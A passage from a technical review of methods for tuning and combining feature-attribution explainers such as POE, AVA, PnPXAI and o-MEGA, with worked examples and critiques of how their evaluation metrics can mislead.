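- For worst-case continuity, POE gives each patient a number $\Delta_n$ that must be at least as large as the squared difference from every other patient's explanation. It then minimises the sum of these numbers.
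- For compactness, it gives each entry a number that must be at least as large as the entry's absolute value, and again minimises the sum. On its own, this is a linear program.

Solving for all patients together makes each patient's explanation depend on who else is on the list. In their main experiments, Tadesse and colleagues set every $S_{nm}$ to 1, so all inputs count as equally similar. The best solution then moves each patient's slopes towards the average for the whole list, dividing their distance from that average by $1 + 2N\lambda$ for $N$ patients. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the distance is divided by 3 for 100 patients and by 21 for 1,000. A clinic with a growing list would therefore give its patients increasingly similar explanations unless it rescaled the weights. It would also need a similarity measure that distinguishes similar patients from dissimilar ones, since continuity concerns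 only similar patients.

When patients arrive one at a time, POE needs a function that can explain any input. Tadesse and colleagues find it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which can favour functions that give similar values to similar inputs. They treat the model's slopes at a set of stored inputs as noisy observations of an unknown explanation function. They prove that, as the number of stored inputs grows, the most probable function given these observations approaches the one that minimises the weighted loss.

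In the two-input example with $\lambda = 1$, each input's explanation is two thirds of its own slope plus one third of the other's. Similarly, the Gaussian process explains a new patient by combining the stored slopes, with weights that depend on similarity.

This version covers only slope matching, average continuity and smoothness, so a physician who needs short lists for new patients can't use it as it stands. To test it, Tadesse and colleagues explained 1,000 photographs for ResNet-50, an image classifier, with up to 1,000 other photographs as stored inputs. For both this network and their simpler functions, the total loss approached the fixed-list optimum exponentially fast as they stored more inputs. In tests with one feature, 100 stored points near the new input worked better than 100 spread over the whole range, as long as the nearby points covered the region the kernel treats as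 similar. But each new input then needs its own calculation.

### How POE compares with other explainers

On most of the test functions, POE was the only method whose explanations covered the whole front between correctness and continuity. MOFAE, the genetic search, missed the most stable explanations for the cubic and exponential functions, and some of its explanations for a cubic function with interactions were not on the front. For inputs with few features, POE took 0.00 seconds per choice of weights (to two decimal places), compared with 0.13 seconds per setting for LIME, 0.39 for SmoothGrad and 40.51 for MOFAE. Tadesse and colleagues report a larger gap for inputs with many features, such as images. However, POE becomes slower when the chosen properties require solving a quadratic program.

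POE minimises the losses used in the comparison exactly, so it should win, and the useful result is how far the other methods fall short. The comparison put LIME and SHAP at a disadvantage. In the published formula for LIME, the surrogate has no intercept, so its line must pass through the origin. For $f = x^3$ at $x = 2$, such a line has a slope of 4 in a very small neighbourhood, while the true slope is 12. An ordinary LIME surrogate has an intercept and would find the true slope. SHAP also had higher losses on some functions. Tadesse and colleagues suggest that this may be because it has no settings to tune, but Kernel SHAP's background data is a setting that changes the exact answer. Matching slopes also favours methods that return slopes over methods that return contributions, as SHAP does.

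The choice of method can change which feature an explanation ranks as most important. On a cubic function, POE's explanations at three weightings agreed on the top feature for 78 to 85 per cent of inputs, while POE and the other methods agreed for 67 to 79 per cent.

POE needs the model's gradients, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP need only its outputs. POE is therefore of little use for a random forest, whose gradients are zero almost everywhere.

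### When averaging improves both correctness and stability

In the two-input example, any gain in stability makes the explanation less correct, because the model's slopes are 4 and 0. But explanations can also vary more than the model does. Yeh and colleagues show that if an explanation is much more sensitive to the input than the model is, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. Reducing this excess sensitivity can improve both stability and correctness.

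Their remedy is to replace each explanation with a weighted average of the explanations at nearby inputs. They prove that the result is less sensitive than the original explanations around the input are on average, and that its infidelity is also lower under certain assumptions. An example with ripples shows when to expect this. Let

$$f(x) = 20x + 5\sin(20x)$$

This model is a rising straight line with small waves added, so its slope varies between −80 and 120. At $x = 0$ the slope is 120. Averaging the slope over a region that contains many waves gives 20, the slope of the line.

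| Size of the noise in $x$ (standard deviation) | Infidelity of the exact slope, 120 | Infidelity of the averaged slope, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,512.5 | 12.5 |
| Very small, $s$ | almost 0 | about $10{,}000s^2$ |

If the noise covers several waves, the averaged slope is more stable and its infidelity is 200 times lower. If the noise is much smaller than a wave, the exact slope is right and averaging makes it wrong. In general, averaging improves correctness when the model responds to the chosen changes in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood and the errors of the separate explanations partly cancel. It reduces correctness when the explanations differ because the model responds differently from one point to another. *On the (In)fidelity* is therefore compatible with *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of such properties, which warns that averaging over a region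 can drastically reduce faithfulness.

If the measurement error in a blood test spans several of the model's waves, the averaged slope is the better guide for a physician judging how much that error matters.

### Averaging over other patients

Bhatt and colleagues propose AVA (Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents), which averages the Shapley values of real patients instead of random points. It uses the training cases nearest to the new patient and gives closer cases more weight. They compare this to a doctor who draws on experience of similar patients.

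The table compares AVA with ordinary SHAP on census incomes (Adult), flower measurements (Iris) and hospital records with 17 features (MIMIC). Sensitivity here is the average distance between the explanations of nearby cases. The effective number of features comes from the average entropy.

| Dataset | Sensitivity, SHAP | Sensitivity, AVA | Effective features, SHAP | Effective features, AVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
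| Adult | 0.16 | 0.07 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Iris | 0.22 | 0.13 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| MIMIC | 0.47 | 0.31 | 10.3 | 13.6 |

AVA was more stable on all three datasets, but on the hospital records it spread the attribution over more features. Bhatt and colleagues report no faithfulness score for AVA, which matters because the average includes the neighbours' explanations but not the patient's own. They prove that the result is still a set of Shapley values, but these divide up the neighbours' average payoff instead of the patient's, so the explanation won't show if the model treats this patient unusually.

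Averaging can also make explanations use more features. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which use one feature each but average to $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which uses two. They therefore propose two methods that combine several explainers while reducing entropy. The first moves each explanation towards the average, one feature at a time, as long as entropy keeps falling, and also tries moving from the average towards each explanation. The second, region shrinking, repeatedly looks for the point of lowest entropy on the line between two explanations.

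For one image of a handwritten 4, the best single explainer had an entropy of 3.688, equivalent to about 40 equally important pixels. The first method reduced this to 3.575 (36 pixels) and region shrinking to 3.208 (25 pixels), but one image is little evidence. When two explanations match in the sign of every feature, no weighted average of them has lower entropy than the better of the two. Region shrinking can therefore achieve lower entropy than both only by cancelling features to which the explainers give opposite signs. This is a concern because it may remove a pixel from the explanation even if the model relies on it.

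### Choosing the mixture for each prediction

*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) also mixes explainers, but calculates the best weights for each prediction. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The method can minimise infidelity, average sensitivity or a weighted sum of the two. With squared distances, each objective is a quadratic function of the weights, so a standard solver finds the optimum.

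The guarantee holds because the loss of a mixture equals the weighted average of the separate losses minus a term for how much the explanations disagree. Suppose the true slope is 4 and two explainers return 3 and 6. Their infidelities under noise are $s^2$ and $4s^2$, which average $2.5s^2$. An equal mixture returns 4.5, with an infidelity of $0.25s^2$, because the disagreement term is $2.25s^2$. Weights of two thirds and one third give exactly 4. But if the explainers return 5 and 6, using the first alone is best, because no mixture of the two falls below 5.

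The same identity shows that a mixture of two explainers can be more stable than either one alone. If one explainer's output rises from 3 to 5 between two similar inputs and the other's falls from 5 to 3, an equal mixture stays at 4. Bhatt and colleagues argued that the least sensitive mixture puts all its weight on one explainer, but they minimised only an upper limit on the sensitivity.

The method has to estimate the losses from samples. Decker and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gap between the estimated best mixture and the true one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of samples. They used 50 samples to choose the weights and 200 new ones to test them.

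The next table gives some of their results for 500 photographs and the ResNet18 network. The mixtures combine seven explainers, of which Guided backpropagation was the most stable and Integrated Gradients had the lowest infidelity. Lower scores are better in both columns. The instability score is the change in the explanation relative to the change in the input.

| Explanation | Instability | Infidelity |
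|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 3.61 | 3.21 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.69 | 3.14 |
| Simple average of all seven | 5.33 | 3.16 |
| Mixture optimised for infidelity | 5.73 | 2.82 |
| Mixture optimised for stability | 3.27 | 2.97 |
| Mixture optimised for both | 3.62 | 2.83 |

The mixture optimised for both infidelity and stability is far more stable than the one optimised for infidelity alone, and its infidelity is only 0.01 higher. Even the mixture optimised for stability alone has lower infidelity than any single explainer. Decker and colleagues chose the weights with an infidelity measure that blurs pixels, while the scores in this table come from replacing pixels with zeros, so the gains carried over to a slightly different test. Among the three optimised mixtures, lower infidelity still comes with lower stability, but all three offer a much better combination of the two than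 the single explainers do.

The stability objective compares the same mixture at both inputs. But the method chooses new weights for each prediction, so two similar patients could get different mixtures, and their explanations could differ more than the objective measures. The weights often covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 across photographs.

Mixing explanations can also save the user from having to choose one setting in advance for every image. Decker and colleagues combined six versions of LIME, pairing each of two ways of dividing an image into patches with each of three levels of sparsity. The optimiser gave more weight to the sparse versions when the object filled less than 20 per cent of the image than when it filled over 60 per cent.

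In Tadesse and colleagues' tests, this kind of mixing took 33 seconds per weighting and sometimes missed the front, because the explainers in a mixture limit how good it can be. Adding explainers with different kinds of error should help more than adding similar ones.

### Which property helps people with which task?

All these methods leave the user to decide which properties matter. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested which properties matter by measuring how well people performed tasks with explanations optimised for different ones. These tasks have right answers, unlike the ratings that Chandramouli and colleagues collected.

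They made four types of explanation: faithful, sparse (two features), robust (the same attribution for every input), and both sparse and robust. Within each constraint, they aimed to make the explanation as faithful as possible. Participants saw the attributions as advice from a researcher who studies aliens, so that they couldn't rely on medical knowledge. There were three tasks:

- **Forbidden features:** did the doctor use the alien's glow, which the law forbids, in the diagnosis?
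- **Counterfactual simulation:** one measurement has changed, so will the alien's risk score go up or down?
- **Forward simulation:** will the diagnosis be healthy or sick? Some participants did this task under time pressure.

Nofshin and colleagues first ran the tasks on simulated users, which were small decision trees trained on ten examples. To imitate time pressure, they limited some of these users to adding up the two largest attributions. They simulated 18 conditions and chose four that showed clear differences. They then recruited 287 people online. Of these, 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving a median of ten for each combination of task and explanation. Each person studied ten examples and answered 30 questions.

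| Task | Best for simulated users | Result for all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden features | Faithful | Faithful beat the other three |
| Counterfactual simulation | Robust | Robust beat sparse, but not clearly the other two |
| Forward simulation | Faithful and sparse | Faithful beat sparse and robust combined |
| Forward simulation, time pressure | Sparse | No significant differences |

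The simulation predicted 17 differences between explanation types. Seven were significant when all participants were included, and none was significant in the opposite direction. Among the top half of participants in each group, 13 were significant, including the advantage of sparse over faithful explanations under time pressure.

The result on forbidden features is the most convincing, and it confirms that a short list can hide a feature the model uses. The model often used glow only slightly, so a list of the two largest attributions showed it as zero. One participant noticed that the researcher's advice gave zero for glow "even in the non-compliant examples". The hospital that wants to know whether its model uses a patient's insurance faces the same problem.

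Robust explanations helped with counterfactuals because of the model that Nofshin and colleagues chose, which adds up terms like the rippled function above, with steady trends of 20, −1, −20 and 1 in different features. For a feature with a trend of 20, the exact slope has the wrong sign at 44 per cent of values. In one question, a measurement fell by 15 units. The trend then changes the output by at least 15 and the waves change it by at most 10, so the trend always gives the right answer. The constant explanation was useful because it described that trend. Even so, several participants with robust explanations did well by working out rules from the examples and ignoring the explanation.

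The results for forward simulation are harder to interpret. For this task's model, the sparse explanation was already fully faithful. To get a longer faithful explanation for comparison, Nofshin and colleagues added or subtracted 0.6 where the attribution should have been zero. By their own measure, the longer explanation had an error of 0.07 at the explained input, compared with 0.04 for the sparse one. If people under time pressure did better with the sparse explanation, the false entries in the longer one may be part of the reason.

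The figures for the top half should also be treated with caution. Selecting the best performers in each group reduces the spread within the groups but keeps chance differences between them, so the usual tests give significant results too often. A third of the questions were ones that simulated users had answered correctly with the explanation expected to be best. This could also favour the prediction, although Nofshin and colleagues included other questions to guard against it.

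They could build these explanations because they had written the models themselves. When they sampled random attributions instead, they rarely found sets with clearly different properties. They left complex or unknown models to future work. POE could produce such sets for any model with usable gradients, but Tadesse and colleagues tested its explanations only with calculated losses, not with people.

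## Tuning toolkits and the reliability of the scores they maximise

Some toolkits tune explainers automatically, so users don't have to write a search or a loss function. The toolkit runs an explainer with many settings, scores the results and returns the settings with the best score. But the scoring metrics have settings too, and changing those can reverse the ranking of two explainers even when their explanations stay the same.

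### PnPXAI and its default score

PnPXAI comes from a group at KAIST, a Korean university. It detects what kind of model the user has, lists the explainers that work with it, and tunes each one by grid search, which tries every combination of settings from a fixed list. It has metrics for correctness, continuity and compactness, but by default the search maximises only a correctness score, ABPC (area between perturbation curves).

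ABPC removes features from the input step by step, replacing them with baseline values. It does this once with the most important features first and once with the least important first. If the explanation ranks the features well, the probability of the predicted class falls quickly the first time and slowly the second. ABPC is the average gap between the two curves:

$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[p_k^{\text{least first}} - p_k^{\text{most first}}\big]$$

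Here $p_k$ is the probability after $k$ steps. The package's documentation, OpenXAIProject's *Metrics*, gives a default of ten steps. The score lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better.

Suppose a model's predicted probability is $(4a + 3b + c)/8$, the patient has 1 on every feature, and the baseline is 0. For the explanation $(4, 3, 1)$, the curves are:

| Features removed | Least important first | Most important first | Gap |
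|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ABPC is 0.25. An explanation that swaps $a$ and $b$ gets 0.17.

Only the order of the features affects ABPC, so $(2, 1.5, 0.5)$ and $(100, 2, 1)$ also score 0.25. This helps when comparing LIME with Kernel SHAP, because LIME's slopes and Kernel SHAP's contributions can differ in size and still give the same order. But a tuner that maximises ABPC can't detect attributions of the wrong size. A physician who wants to know whether one measurement matters twice as much as another needs a different score.

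(PnPXAI's paper cites work on fairness metrics as the source of ABPC. The online catalogue that DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, publishes with Dembinsky and colleagues' review instead credits two papers from 2020, by Nguyen and colleagues and Schulz and colleagues.)

### Liver scans, kidney patients and a survey

The PnPXAI paper tested the tuning on a network that predicts whether a CT slice contains a liver tumour. The toolkit found 14 suitable explainers and tuned each for ABPC. The paper then compared the heatmaps with outlines of the liver and its tumours drawn by medical institutions, measuring what share of the attribution and how many of the highest-ranked pixels fell inside the outline.

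Tuning improved both measures for most explainers, with large gains for LIME and Kernel SHAP. The developers conclude that the most important setting for these two is how the software divides the image into regions. This is plausible because both methods give every pixel in a region the same attribution. If a region has 60 pixels inside the liver and 40 outside, 40 per cent of its attribution falls outside the liver, regardless of what the network does. But the grid search could change other settings at the same time, so the gains alone don't show how much of the improvement came from changing the regions.

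The test is useful because the outlines were not used in the tuning, but it measures agreement with anatomy, which is coherence rather than correctness. The developers accepted highlighting anywhere in the liver, since the network might recognise either the tumour or the shape of the healthy tissue. If the network also used other organs, perhaps to judge how high in the body the slice was, a correct explanation would highlight them and score lower.

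A second case used a network that predicts kidney injury in intensive care from 79 features. LIME and Integrated Gradients ranked more of the known medical markers, such as creatinine, near the top than Kernel SHAP and another method did, and also had the highest ABPC. With only four explainers, this is weak evidence that ABPC correlates with anything else of value.

The developers also surveyed 31 people who work on machine learning. Participants gave the tuning feature 3.94 out of 5 for satisfaction, slightly below the other three features, which scored between 3.97 and 4.13. Of the 27 who had used explainers before, 70 per cent said that explanations were hard to trust. The survey asked about the software's convenience and usefulness, so it doesn't show whether people understand a model better with tuned explanations.

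### Current software: one property at a time

The package page for PnPXAI 0.1.4 documents a faster search than the paper does. The search uses the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which divides past trials into better and worse groups and favours settings that are more common in the better group. It runs 50 trials by default. The documented call still takes one explainer and one metric, so it doesn't balance several properties. Users can add their own metrics, including a weighted sum of several properties, but for a weighted sum they would have to choose weights and scales, as in AutoXAI.

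The page's example also sets the search to "maximize", next to a comment that reads "less is better". Lower scores are better for PnPXAI's continuity metric, so a user who copied that line would get the least stable settings in the search.

The compactness metric has a more serious problem. The documentation cites Bhatt and colleagues' entropy of the features' shares, but the code sorts the attributions into ten bins by size and takes the entropy of the bin counts. If every pixel has the same attribution, all the attributions fall into one bin and the entropy is zero.

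| Heatmap with 100 pixels | Entropy of the shares | Entropy of the bin counts |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel has all the attribution | 0 | 0.06 |
| All pixels have equal attribution | 4.61 | 0 |

Lower entropy should mean a more compact explanation, but the code gives its best score to a uniform heatmap, which is the least compact explanation possible. A search that minimises this score could therefore find settings that make the explanation useless.

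### o-MEGA: fidelity and plausibility

*o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar tool for text. Its test case is a language model that helps fact-checkers by matching social media posts to previously checked claims. o-MEGA searches over 11 explainers and their settings using Optuna, a library that includes TPE and NSGA-II. The user can combine two groups of scores in a weighted sum or treat them as separate objectives.

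The first group measures faithfulness by comprehensiveness, which tests the model without the selected words, and sufficiency, which tests it with only those words. The second measures plausibility, the overlap between the explanation and the words that people marked as the reason for the match. Five annotators marked the words, and 512 pairs of posts and claims remained after the researchers dropped those without a majority. The table shows some of the results with equal weights.

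| Explainer | Average | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.963 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.797 | 0.627 | 0.967 |
| Saliency | 0.794 | 0.621 | 0.966 |
| LIME | 0.781 | 0.599 | 0.962 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.757 | 0.563 | 0.952 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.641 | 0.354 | 0.927 |

Kriš and colleagues recommend occlusion, which hides a few neighbouring words at a time and records the change in output. But faithfulness scores vary by only 0.040 across all 11 explainers, while plausibility scores vary by 0.321, so with equal weights, plausibility determines which explainer ranks first. On faithfulness alone, Gradient SHAP and Saliency score higher than occlusion. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that plausibility and faithfulness don't necessarily correlate, so a search like this can favour explanations that match the annotators' reasons over those that reflect how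 the model reached its output.

The comparison also gave LIME and Kernel SHAP little chance of scoring well. The search tried them with only 80 or 90 samples, whereas the usual defaults are in the thousands. For LIME, it tried kernel widths of 450 and 750 with two distance measures. One was cosine distance, which can't exceed 2, so every sample has a weight of more than 0.9999 at either width, and the choice of width has practically no effect.

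Kriš and colleagues compared search methods. An exhaustive search of 35 combinations took 1.11 hours, and TPE took 0.38 hours for 14 trials. With the weighted sum, both chose Saliency, which scored 0.784. With separate objectives, both chose occlusion, and the exhaustive search found a version that scored 0.957 for faithfulness and 0.646 for plausibility. Those two scores average 0.80, which is higher than 0.784, so the exhaustive search with the weighted sum should have chosen that version too if it covered the same combinations with the same data and equal weights. Kriš and colleagues don't explain why the results differ.

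NSGA-II and its successor NSGA-III both chose Saliency, with identical scores. Optuna's default population for both is 50, so if the researchers kept it, 14 trials were too few to complete the first generation. The algorithms would then only have sampled at random, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well genetic algorithms tune explainers.

### Mapping the settings before choosing one

A user can map how each setting affects the score instead of going straight to the best one. In his master's thesis, *Explaining the Explainer*, van der Spek (2023) designed such a study for LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE, which explains an image by hiding random parts of it. He used the DIANNA library on handwritten zeros and ones and on sentences from film reviews.

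For images, LIME's grid had 600 combinations of four sample counts, six numbers of image regions, five kernel widths from 0.05 to 100, and five ridge penalty strengths. Kernel SHAP had 168 combinations and RISE had 540. Running all of them on 94 images means about 123,000 explanations before any repeats, so this approach suits small models, but it shows whether a good setting is surrounded by other good ones or is an isolated lucky result.

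Van der Spek scored the explanations on correctness and continuity. For images, his correctness score resembles ABPC but compares removing the most important pixels first with removing pixels in random order. An explanation that ranks pixels no better than chance therefore scores about zero. He also chose inputs so that the model's confidence was spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent, because metrics may behave differently when the model is unsure.

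For text, the evaluation removed one word at a time and correlated the change in the output with the word's attribution. It then discarded every correlation that was not significantly positive. For a ten-word sentence, this excludes correlations below about 0.55, including those of explanations that are plainly wrong. Suppose one setting gives a correlation of 0.6 for every sentence, and another gives 0.9 for half of them and 0 for the rest. The true averages are 0.6 and 0.45, but the averages of the remaining correlations are 0.6 and 0.9. A tuner that maximised the second pair of averages would choose the setting that fails on half the sentences.

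### Changing the metric to change the winner

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how far someone could change a comparison of explainers by adjusting the metric alone. They compared Kernel SHAP with Saliency, which uses the model's slope at each pixel, and LRP, which passes the output back through the network's layers. The metric removed the most important pixels first and measured the area under the probability curve, so lower scores were better. Its settings were:

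- the number of pixels to remove at each step (three options);
- what to replace them with: uniform noise, Gaussian noise or a blurred version of the image;
- whether to normalise the attributions first.

All 18 combinations are common choices in published work. For handwritten digits, Saliency had the best (lowest) score with uniform noise, at 20.23, compared with 23.94 for Kernel SHAP and 25.19 for LRP. With blurring, LRP had the best score, at 19.31, and Saliency scored 22.96.

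Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched for the settings that most favoured each explainer over the other two. On a set of medical images for detecting pneumonia, they could make any of the three win:

| Explainer | Starting settings | Settings favouring LRP | Settings favouring Saliency | Settings favouring Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 21.31 | 43.53 | 25.86 | 26.42 |
| Saliency | 23.28 | 47.42 | 19.61 | 19.95 |
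| Kernel SHAP | 22.06 | 45.30 | 19.99 | 19.55 |

Only scores within a column are comparable. The images have 784 pixels, so removing 28 at a time takes 28 steps, and removing 14 takes 56. The published areas seem to be sums over the steps, since a curve of 28 probabilities can't have an area of 43.53. Wickstrøm and colleagues report improving a single explainer's score by up to 130 per cent. Part of that improvement probably comes from taking fewer steps.

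The same thing can happen by accident when a user tunes Kernel SHAP's background data. In the earlier example with $f = 4a + 3b + c$, comparing the patient with healthy volunteers gave $(2, 1.5, 0.5)$, and comparing the patient with the clinic's other patients gave $(0, 1.5, -0.5)$. The table gives the infidelity of both under random removal, with each group's averages as the metric's baseline.

| Explanation | Metric's baseline: volunteers | Metric's baseline: other patients |
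|---|---|---|
| Compared with volunteers | 0 | 3.5 |
| Compared with other patients | 3.5 | 0 |

Each explanation gets a perfect score from the metric that shares its baseline. A search over backgrounds would therefore return whichever one matches the metric, without showing the user which comparison the physician needs. Some baselines also make part of the test meaningless. For example, replacing pixels with zero changes nothing where an image is already black.

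Continuity scores depend on how far the neighbours are from the original input. PnPXAI's metric tries eight random neighbours, adding noise of up to 0.2 to each pixel, and records the largest relative change in the explanation. Van der Spek used noise of up to 0.05. If the explanation changes smoothly and the pixels are on the same scale, quadrupling the noise makes the score about four times as large. With thousands of pixels to vary, eight random neighbours are also unlikely to include the one that changes the explanation most.

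In *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) call it manipulation to optimise explanations for a metric without making them reflect the model better, and they note that this can be unintentional. Someone using a tuning toolkit in good faith can therefore do it too. A toolkit holds the metric fixed and searches over the explainer's settings, whereas Wickstrøm and colleagues held the explanations fixed and searched over the metric's settings. Either search can raise the score by exploiting a quirk of the metric.

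### A fidelity score stuck at 0.62

An audit from August 2026 shows a score that gave a tuner almost nothing to work with. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, trained models to predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 83 features and explained 30 predictions from each. They took the $k$ features that the explainer ranked highest, replaced them with their averages, and calculated

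$$F_k = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\text{without top }k})|}{|f(x)|}$$

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Some of the results were:

| Model | Explainer | 3 removed | 10 removed | 82 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost | LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.735 |
| Neural network | LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.734 |

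For XGBoost, a model made of many small decision trees, the score was practically the same for both explainers, however many features were removed. A search that used this score would choose between settings based on differences in the third decimal place.

Ralinirina and colleagues attribute the flat line to overconfidence. They argue that when a model's outputs are always close to 0 or 1, removing features shifts them by about the same amount whichever features they are. But they removed only the top-ranked features, so they didn't test this. The model may instead rely on a few features that both explainers placed in their top three. Removing the other 79 would then change nothing, and the flat line would show that the explainers had worked. Removing three random features would help to decide between these explanations. If the score stayed near 1, the explainers would have found the features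 that matter. If it fell to 0.62 again, the metric would be insensitive to which features are removed.

The researchers also interpret the formula backwards. A score near 1 means that removing the top features hardly changed the prediction, but they take it as a sign of a noticeable change. For the neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by 1.6 per cent on average, and removing SHAP's changed it by 16.1 per cent. SHAP was therefore much better at finding features that matter, yet LIME got the higher fidelity score.

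This error carries over into the Trust Score, which averages fidelity and robustness. For the neural network, LIME scores 0.812 and SHAP 0.729. Replacing fidelity with one minus fidelity gives 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP, which reverses the ranking. A tuner that maximised the published score would favour explanations that rank irrelevant features highest.

The robustness score can also count empty explanations as perfectly stable. For some XGBoost predictions, SHAP gave all 83 features an attribution of zero. The researchers added a tiny number to each attribution so that they could divide by the total, which gave every feature an equal share and made any two empty explanations identical. This may have helped XGBoost with SHAP get the highest robustness score in the audit, 0.978.

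### Checking a tuned explainer

Dembinsky and colleagues explain that no metric alone can show whether an explanation is correct, because a true answer to compare it with would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which the user lacks. Several checks can still expose a tuned score that has become meaningless.

The easiest check is to score explanations with known defects. A random ranking, an all-zero attribution and an equal share for every feature should all score badly on correctness. If one of them scores as well as the tuned explanation, the search has exploited a flaw in the metric. This check would have exposed the reversed formula in the Madagascar audit, and the same check on compactness would have exposed the problem with PnPXAI's binning.

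Scoring the tuned explanations with a second metric, which the search never uses, shows whether the gain is specific to the first. PnPXAI used liver outlines for this check, and Decker and colleagues switched from blurring pixels to replacing them with zeros. The second metric should be substantially different from the first. ABPC and van der Spek's deletion score share one of their two curves, so they tend to agree even when both are wrong. The second metric should also measure the same kind of attribution as the first, or a correct explanation may score poorly on it.

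When settings apply to a whole dataset, the user can tune them on some patients and report scores for the rest. The 442 patients in the Diabetes data, for example, might be split into 300 for tuning and 142 for testing. Kriš and colleagues describe no such split for their 512 pairs. When the tuner chooses settings separately for each patient, as OptiLIME does, fresh samples around the same patient can serve as the held-out data. In both cases, held-out data reveal only overfitting, and not flaws in the metric itself, such as insensitivity to the size of the attributions.

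Repeating the search with different random seeds shows whether it keeps choosing similar settings. If a score has a standard deviation of 11 per cent, like AutoXAI's infidelity with its shortcuts, the difference between two finalists' averages over five runs each has a standard error of about 7 per cent. A gap of less than about 14 per cent could easily be due to chance. More seeds shrink this margin but can't remove an error that every run shares, such as one caused by an unsuitable baseline.

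The closest thing to a direct test of correctness is to plant a ground truth: the user builds or trains a model whose reasoning is partly known and checks whether the tuned explainer recovers it. Zhao and colleagues did this for BayLIME with hidden triggers. For tabular data, the model can be a formula such as $4a + 3b + c$, but the user has to decide in advance whether the explainer should recover the slopes or the contributions. Success shows only that the explainer works on the planted model. A trigger that dominates the prediction is easier to find than a weak interaction between two blood tests, so the planted effects should be about as strong and as complicated as those the user expects in the real model.

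Finally, the user can report how the result changes with the metric's settings. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks the explainers at every reasonable setting and averages the ranks. Over their four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41, where lower is better. On ImageNet, Saliency had the worst average rank even though it came first at the starting settings and at all three sets of manipulated settings, including those chosen to favour a rival. A few settings can therefore give the wrong impression. The published standard deviations need some caution, since one entry gives an average of 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.00, although the only possible ranks on this scale are 0, 0.33 and 0.67.

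For a correctness metric, this check needs no new explanations, because only the scoring changes. Checking continuity takes more computation, because changing the radius requires explaining new neighbours. An average over all common settings can include many that are irrelevant to the user's question. A physician concerned about errors in a blood test can instead ask the laboratory how large they usually are and set the metric's noise to that size before tuning. The physician then only needs to check whether the ranking holds if the laboratory's figure is somewhat wrong.
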